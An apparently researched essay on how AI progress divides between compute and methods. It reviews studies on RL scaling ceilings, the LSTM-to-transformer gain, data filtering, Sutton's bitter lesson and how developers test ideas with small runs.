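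Several studies from 2026 help explain what sets the ceiling. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide RL compute between problems per step, attempts per problem and training steps. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of tests, it remained at 512 even though the researchers tried up to 2,048.

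Extra attempts matter most on hard problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one success for it to learn from, while 512 attempts have a 99% chance. Cheng and colleagues found that on easy problems, the extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. They argue that we should expect a ceiling when the base model and the problems stay fixed.

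The base model also affects how fast RL works. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained chess models on human games and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. So better pretraining can raise the return on RL, and a fixed exchange rate between the two doesn't account for this. In mathematics, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn more efficiently but that this benefit levels off, though its largest model had only 72 billion parameters.

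The chess study also suggests that more inference compute can partly replace RL. RL greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models solved about as many before RL as after it, and extra pretraining often helped more. This partly supports Ord's view, since much of RL's benefit was that models could solve in one attempt what had previously taken several. On hard puzzles, however, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never tried, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

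RL need not follow the same scaling law in every setting. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so they used a version of chess's Elo rating to rank agents by how often one outscored another on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual chess scale, this means an agent would outscore one with a tenth of the compute almost four times in five. The trend predicted results with up to a hundred times more compute.

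In one of the games, however, the best model size did not always rise with compute, even though the overall trend looked smooth. Zheng and colleagues connect this to the known problem that learning one skill can interfere with learning others, and they argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments. This is a good reason not to assume a scaling curve from mathematics will hold for office work.

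### Is it the same scaling as pretraining?

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He said that scores rise with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of RL tasks as well as in mathematics contests.

Amodei's description doesn't contradict Ord, whose graphs also show scores rising with the logarithm of compute. One line can be half as steep as another and still be straight. The description also fits the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues, because the middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The chess study uses such a line for runs that stop well before the ceiling.

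Public data aren't enough to tell whether RL and pretraining give returns of the same size. Testing this would require Anthropic's scores at several levels of RL compute, with the base model, problems and answer length held fixed, and the same kind of scores for larger pretraining runs. The runs would also have to be long enough to reveal any ceiling. Amodei can see data that outsiders can't, so his statement is some evidence, but he leads a company with an interest in continued scaling and gave no figures that others could check.

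### Tasks with checkable answers

The RL behind these results depends on a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. These checks take little compute, so the program can grade millions of attempts.

In a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from the difference between each reward and the group's average. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems therefore stop being useful once the model can solve them reliably. Khatri and colleagues stopped using any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which helped in their tests. A developer who wants to keep scaling RL needs a supply of new problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

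Simple rules for checking answers work less well outside mathematics and code. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compared marking by a fixed rule with marking by a trained model. When training with the rule grew from 20,000 to 60,000 examples, the average mathematics score rose from 58.2% to 63.1%, but the score on questions from many subjects fell from 26.2% to 20.1%. With the trained model as judge, performance kept improving. This is probably because a correct answer in history or economics can take many forms and a rigid rule rejects some of them, so adding compute means more training on incorrect marks.

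A trained judge can be wrong, and it also uses compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) therefore counts the compute used for judging as part of the RL budget. Rewarding only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little guidance. Judging each step gives more guidance but leaves less compute for attempts.

Khatri and colleagues found that training on their problem collection also raised scores on AIME, but AIME is mathematics too, so this doesn't show how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other kinds of task. Even within mathematics, runs with few problems per step stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A run that trained on mathematics and code together improved steadily at both, which shows that one model can learn two subjects by RL, but not that either helped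 the other.

The broader evidence is mixed. Reasoning models brought no gain on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI says that much of the work on RL since o1 and o3 has gone into applying it to new domains. Developers would have less need to do this if training on mathematics and code were enough, though they might still do it to get the best results. Amodei's "wide variety" of tasks doesn't show whether such training is enough, because he was describing tasks that Anthropic trains on.

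To test directly whether gains from RL carry over to other fields, researchers could train a model with RL on mathematics alone, then compare it with its base model on unrelated work such as legal drafting, keeping their answers the same length. If the gains were small, developers would have to build problems and a reliable way of judging answers for each new field, and this work would limit the scaling of RL even where chips were plentiful.

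## How much past progress came from compute, and how much from methods and data?

Over the past decade, developers used vastly more compute and also changed how they design and train models. Most estimates attribute more of the progress to compute than to these changes. The split depends on what one compares, because the most important change in method, the move from an older network design to the transformer, appears to help developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little.

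Researchers usually compare the contributions of methods and compute by estimating how much compute a better method saves. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss with an old method and 25 units with a new one. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because switching to it helps as much as using four times as much compute with the old one.

To reach a much lower loss, the same developer might need 10,000 units with the old method and 500 with the new one. The gain has risen from 4 to 20, so the new method is a scale-dependent innovation. If the gain had stayed at 4, the method would be scale-independent and a single number would fully describe its gain.

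### Where the factor of 22,000 comes from

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the size, amount of training text, publication date and test loss of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then changed the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and tokens count for more in later years:

effective parameters = N × e^(*a* × years)

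effective tokens = D × e^(*b* × years)

If two models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but the newer one has a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. With the best-fitting values of *a* and *b*, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, and a later version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months.

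The figure of a 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating an eight-month halving time from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often cite it for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold.

Over the same years, compute grew about a millionfold. Since the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. A millionfold increase equals six tenfold steps, and a 22,000-fold increase equals about 4.3, so compute gets 58% of the credit. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text. The share was 59% between a 2012 network and a 2016 network, but 93% between an early transformer and GPT-3.

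The formula uses the date as a stand-in for the quality of methods, which assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this could bias the result. If teams with better methods used less text, the fit would underestimate how much extra text helps and overestimate how much methods improved over time. The fitted exponent for data was only about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula, which is based on experiments that held the method fixed. Whitfill's first rough correction makes progress about nine times slower, so the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

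Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a review of software progress for Epoch AI. He defines software progress as any improvement in methods or data that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Most of the estimates he collected put that reduction between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess, which counts later training as well as pretraining, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

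Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all point to rapid progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical about such agreement. It argues that three estimates with halving times of six to eight months measure different things, one of them the cost of running models rather than training them.

Ho also raises a problem with his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. If the estimates are anywhere near right, most of the gain must have come from something other than a long series of design changes.

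### What small experiments can account for

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains with ablation experiments. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5%. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave a gain of 1.44x, and a better optimiser gave 1.67x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each processing step instead of after.

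Together, the improvements gave less than their separate results suggest. Based on the individual gains, Gundlach and colleagues expected that reversing four components at once would make the model need 3.55 times the compute, but it needed 1.33 times. They compare reversing a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

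They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. At the loss used for the ablations, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9. Including rough estimates from other papers for better text, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further design change brings the total to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

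### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each design:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times the compute lowers the LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a larger drop of one third, probably in part because the text and tokenization differ. The small difference between the LSTM and the transformer adds up over many tenfold increases. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. On the fitted curves, this factor nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

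The modern transformer and the version with older components had almost the same exponent, 0.093 against 0.089, so the team treats the many smaller improvements as scale-independent. But it treats the switch from the 2020 to the 2022 advice on dividing compute between parameters and text as scale-dependent, because following the 2020 advice loses more efficiency as the compute budget grows.

Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

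| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Dividing compute by the 2022 rule instead of the 2020 rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, errors in the fitted exponents or many small improvements could explain the difference.

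The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and its size and training text imply a run of roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the team measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the curves still pass through the losses at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they don't have to. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, about twice the current figure.

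Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow their gap with transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain for the transformer, about 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25. But their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which leaves little room for the gain to grow. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain that grew with scale, so their conclusion that it grows is more convincing, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. More recent statistical estimates have the same limitation as Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that methods improve equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP because there wasn't enough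 data to test this.

### Progress compared with what?

When a method's gain grows with compute, a researcher can measure rapid progress in methods even though nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers built with the same recipe but more compute each year. The recipe uses a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. They assume that it always needs half the compute of a dense transformer, which uses every parameter for every token.

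The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a dense transformer. The table gives an example in which the gain over an LSTM starts at an arbitrary value of 100.

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 266× | 2× |
| 5 | 1,150× | 2× |

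Both columns are correct. The LSTM column grows because developers are using the transformer, which was already a better design, at scales where its advantage is larger. The 63% annual rate therefore doesn't measure how fast researchers find new methods, and a forecaster would be wrong to expect it to continue with compute held fixed.

The example may understate the gain from mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains over dense transformers, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Both found that the gain kept growing with compute. If they are right, the last column would rise too. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but they suggest that even more of past progress was scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues found.

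*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme formula to show how the usual calculation goes wrong. Researchers often assume that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. They can't observe A, so they divide capability by compute. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that capital and labour don't explain. The paper's alternative is

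capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100. If compute doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. Someone who divides capability by compute gets 10 before and 20 after, and concludes that methods became twice as good, although A never changed. If A doubles to 200 while compute stays at 10, capability doesn't change at all, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Real methods are surely somewhere between the two formulas. The transformer did beat the LSTM on small budgets, just by less.

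### Better text or better models?

The experiments with LSTMs leave out most of what developers have done to improve training text. Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His example is Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement mainly to training text that is much closer to the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no major benchmark includes them.

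This kind of improvement wouldn't show up as a lower loss on ordinary web text. A co-author of the LSTM study made a similar point in reply to Millidge's essay, saying that the study's gains are in loss, not in performance on practical tasks. So the study and Millidge can both be right.

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new text with equal compute. In September 2026, two researchers published a small experiment of this kind. They chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because a model's loss depends on which text it has learned from.

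At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 training text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while the same switch in model recipe gave 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to identify the pages that help a model most.

The experimenters describe the gains from the recipe and the text as mostly independent, since adding a fixed effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains would multiply to a 44-fold improvement, and the combined improvement they report, 1.57-fold a year for six years, is only about 15-fold. As with the ablations, the changes achieve less together than their separate gains imply.

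The result for data also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older web pages. The Pile's variety probably helps little with general questions in plain English, but it might help a model that has to write code.

The experimenters think research on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Large networks tend to become unstable during training, run out of memory or slow down badly when spread over many chips, and much of the research went into solving these problems. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure the value of those solutions, because the 2019 recipe still works at that scale. GPT-4's pretraining is thought to have used about 2.5 million times as much compute.

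But the gain from cleaner text may shrink as compute grows. A small model can learn only a little, so it benefits from training on only the best pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the share of text worth keeping rises with compute. It predicts that a developer with 10^23 FLOP should keep the best 30% of one collection and the best 10% of another, while smaller runs did better with only the best 3%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, it is best not to filter at all.

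So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably doesn't hold for the largest models. Filtering seems to become less valuable with scale, while the transformer and techniques for stable training become more valuable. At GPT-4's scale, improvements to the model could well matter more than filtering. But the experiment didn't test other ways to improve data, such as synthetic text and examples written by experts, which developers now spend heavily on.

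In his review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent innovations both explain a good part of the measured progress, but he isn't sure that either explanation works quantitatively. He notes that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

Some of the gains from data really come from compute used on another model. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Synthetic text that a large model writes for a smaller one also depends on the compute used to train the large model. Developers who can reuse the large model's work do save compute, but this doesn't show that they could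 have reached the same capability from scratch with 3% of the compute.

### Comparing finished models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date, developer and whatever was particular to each model.

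In the main result, a model that answers half the questions correctly would answer about 69% correctly with ten times the compute. Over the period, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The differences between developers were larger. The most efficient, Nvidia and Microsoft, each needed about 60 times less compute than a typical small developer, while DeepSeek needed only 2.3 times less.

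Models from the same developer varied almost as much in efficiency. After allowing for release date, a developer's model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. Some of this variation may be due to specialisation or luck, but it suggests that developers don't fully control how efficient a model is.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The best score in their data rose from 30% (Llama 2 70B) to 85% (GPT-4.5), while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. They calculate that the extra compute explains more than the entire rise, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

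This calculation relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimates used earlier for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 imply that GPT-4.5 used about 2.5 × 10^26, a sixteenth as much. With that lower figure, the same formula attributes about four fifths of the rise to compute instead of all of it, so the main conclusion still holds.

A bigger worry is that the effect of compute differs between groups of models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to only about 61%. With this smaller effect, the paper's formula puts shared progress at about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. If that applies at the frontier, compute accounts for considerably less than 80–90% of the progress. But the smaller effect isn't reliable either, because compute would also look less useful if the compute figures for the largest models were too high.

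Better methods and data clearly mattered a great deal below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold during the period. The study leaves out reasoning models, but including ten of them made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on compute.

The comparison can't show how much of compute's contribution depended on the transformer, because frontier models had stopped using LSTMs long before 2022. If the transformer made each tenfold increase in compute more valuable, Mertens and colleagues would attribute that benefit to compute.

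### Why the credit has no single division

The curves for LSTMs and transformers show the difficulty in numbers. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM and 10^16 FLOP and ends with a transformer and 10^22 FLOP. These are the reducible losses on the fitted curves, the second column being an extrapolation:

| | 10^16 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

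If the developer increases compute first, the loss falls from 3.36 to 1.33, and the switch to a transformer then lowers it to 0.78. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 63% of the reduction. If the developer switches first, the loss falls only to 2.80, and the extra compute then lowers it to 0.78, so compute accounts for 88%. The transformer's share is three times as large when the switch comes second.

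Ho and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over the possible orders, using Shapley values from game theory. In this example, the average would give compute 75% of the credit. That is a fair convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made only one of the two changes. Each change is worth more when the developer also makes the other. An LSTM with 10^22 FLOP would be much worse than a transformer with the same compute, and a transformer with 10^16 FLOP would be far worse than either.

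So we can't use a figure such as "60% compute, 40% ideas" to predict what happens if compute stops growing. We need to know the gains at a fixed amount of compute, which Forethought calculated from the earlier version of the LSTM study. With compute rising as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A developer who had already switched and kept using small compute budgets would have gained only 1.33-fold from the later design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together. Better text would probably have helped that developer much more, given the twelvefold gain at 10^19 FLOP.

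## Why do researchers favour methods that are easy to scale?

Many AI researchers apparently didn't favour scalable methods for most of the field's history. In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that researchers kept building their own knowledge into systems when they should have chosen methods that improve with compute. This seems to have changed at the large laboratories around 2020. Developers had learned to predict the result of a large training run from small ones, which made scalable methods cheap to test and easier to fund. That explains the preference fairly well, though the direct evidence about how researchers choose methods comes from a few individuals.

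### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake specialised methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Building in that knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system during a single research project, when the compute a researcher can afford hardly changes. A few years later, the same money buys far more compute. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, can keep using more compute almost without limit.

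| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Special features of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search and learning from self-play, 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
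| Computer vision | Edges, simple shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks with few built-in assumptions |

Many chess researchers took the 1997 result badly, objecting that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. Sutton admits that researchers could in principle use both human knowledge and more compute. In practice, he says, working on one takes time away from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make general methods harder to use.

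The falling price of compute isn't enough to prove Sutton's case. Suppose expert knowledge makes a chess program as good as a plain program with four times the compute, and the price of compute halves every two years. After four years, the same budget buys enough compute for the plain program to match the expert program's original level. But the expert program also runs on cheaper chips by then, so it is still ahead by a factor of four. It loses that lead only if the advantage from knowledge shrinks as compute grows, or if the knowledge keeps the program from using the extra compute. Sutton claims that this happens in the long run, as built-in knowledge reaches a plateau and "even inhibits further progress".

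His four cases fit that claim, but he picked them to illustrate the lesson and did not count the cases in which specialised methods won. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a program can use extra compute to play millions more games, which is harder to do with a household robot.

### What people still design

Brooks (2019), a roboticist, replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still involved in the process but had moved their work to a different part of it.

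Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, then celebrated for its success at labelling images. Its designers had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. These networks also lacked colour constancy, which lets people recognise a colour under different lighting. Brooks blamed this for a well-known error in which a network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A much bigger training set might fix the problem, but people would have to collect and label it, which he regarded as just another way of building in knowledge.

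Sutton had already written that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so he and Brooks agree about what the networks contain but disagree about how much it matters. One reader of Brooks's essay suggested a sensible middle position: build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The assumption that objects can appear anywhere in an image meets this standard, but a chess rule against giving up the queen does not, because the best move sometimes breaks it.

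Language models have since given both Brooks and Sutton some support. As Brooks would expect, people designed the transformer and the filters that clean up training text, and both let models achieve much more with the same compute. But the transformer is also the kind of design Sutton recommends, because it has no built-in grammar rules or dictionary and its measured advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

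Brooks also worried about cost. He wrote that the approach was not sustainable because Moore's law was slowing and only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. He was right that universities would fall behind. But companies made up for slower improvement in chips by buying many more of them, and training compute kept growing rapidly.

Sutton's side gained another example a month after this exchange, in April 2019, when the AI system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for around 45 minutes, and the benefit of an early decision may come only much later. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had thought that RL would need new algorithms to plan over such long periods. OpenAI instead took proximal policy optimisation, a general RL algorithm it had published in 2017, and ran it on a huge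 scale.

People still did a lot of design work. OpenAI's engineers wrote detailed rewards for intermediate achievements and restricted the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters. The method also did not spread quickly to other problems. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled in 2024 that the big RL efforts after Dota "kind of all fizzled out" on hard problems outside simulated games. In his account, RL became useful there only when it could start from a pretrained language model.

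### How developers test an idea

The researchers Sutton criticised had no good way to know how a method would perform with a thousand times more compute. Developers can now estimate this using scaling laws. They train a series of small models with the current recipe and a matching series with one change, then fit a curve to each series and extend both curves to the planned size. If the new method is still ahead at that size, they usually confirm the result with a medium-sized run before committing to a large one.

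In the following invented example, the old method's reducible loss is C^−0.10 and the new method's is 1.05 × C^−0.12, where C is a run's compute divided by the compute of the smallest run.

| Compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.398 | 0.348 |

A developer who tested only the smallest size would reject the new method. The six test runs use 222 units of compute, about 2% of one run at 10,000, and they show the new method catching up and then pulling ahead as size increases. If its loss at 100 had been 0.64, the developer could have dropped the idea without doing the run at 10,000.

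Methods that scale easily are also cheaper to test. A small test is worth running only if it helps to predict what a large model will do. Developers can make that prediction if a method improves steadily with compute, but they have to pay for a large test first if it has no effect until the model is very large.

The comparison also has to be fair at every size. A learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one, so a good idea can look bad at the smallest or largest sizes. Poor settings for small models had distorted the 2020 advice on model size in this way. Searching for the best settings at full size would defeat the purpose of testing on small models, so developers try to carry settings over from small models to large ones. One technique, μP (maximal update parametrisation), rescales parts of the network so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the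 network gets wider.

Another tool is the "model ladder" that Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used in *DataDecide*. A developer enters a model size and a ratio of tokens to parameters, and the program sets the learning rate and batch size using formulas based on the work of Porian and colleagues. The ladder's developers still chose the number of layers and other dimensions by hand for each size.

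### How often do small tests pick the right winner?

Developers rarely train rejected alternatives at full size, so a good large model doesn't prove that the small tests behind it were right. Magnusson and colleagues trained the alternatives for one common decision, the choice of training text. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random starting points each. This took about 820,000 GPU-hours. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better small models also gave better models at a billion parameters.

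Tests on models with 150 million parameters picked the right winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each test used only about 2% as much compute as a run at a billion parameters, because every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter and compute therefore grew with the square of model size. That accuracy is good for so little compute, though about one decision in five was still wrong.

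Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating. More surprisingly, none gave more correct decisions for the same compute than comparing models at one size. Unlike a single comparison, a curve can show that one collection will overtake another, but it takes several training runs, and extending it probably magnifies any noise in them. For some collections, the standard deviation between otherwise identical billion-parameter runs was as high as two percentage points. The researchers often saw trends cross but had trouble telling real crossings from this noise.

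The compute needed for a good test depends heavily on the skill in question. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models gave useful predictions with 100,000 times less compute than the large ones. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted much better than chance were partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models.

A finer measure can make tests on small models useful. Small models solve so few programming problems that researchers can learn almost nothing from their scores about which training text is better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, their choices between texts went from little better than guesswork to about 80% correct on two programming benchmarks. The same change didn't help to predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

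This 80% isn't a general success rate for small tests. The largest models in the study were trained with about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, while GPT-4's pretraining is thought to have used about 36,000 times as much. The study also compared only training texts. Network designs and RL methods may be easier or harder to judge at a small scale.

### What all the tests cost

Developers run many tests, so the cost can add up even if each one is cheap. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released.

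| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI thus spent about nine times as much on other R&D work as on the final runs. That work included experiments, but also basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while engineers fix errors or wait between runs, so final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

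The figures for individual companies are rough. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and the training cost of one of those models could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company had shown investors before the end of 2024. It also assumed that a reported $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years", corresponded to $2 billion of actual spending that year. The final runs would still be a minority of the total even if these estimates were off by a factor of two.

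Researchers also have to share chips with customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, but that only about half of its compute that year went to R&D, a smaller share than in 2024.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow the invention of better methods. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train the models in each one and noted the capacity of the hardware.

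| Innovation | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (10^12 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a network look back directly at earlier tokens | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
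| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and used about 1/600,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-4. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run used, and a separate limit of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half. A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute. Some of these produce mathematically identical results with less time or memory, so engineers can check them without training a whole model, though even a short test may need many chips, as with ZeRO.

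In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever gave a similar account. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, with only two GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous right away, and that people adopted it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agreed. Confirming an idea can therefore take much more compute than discovering it.

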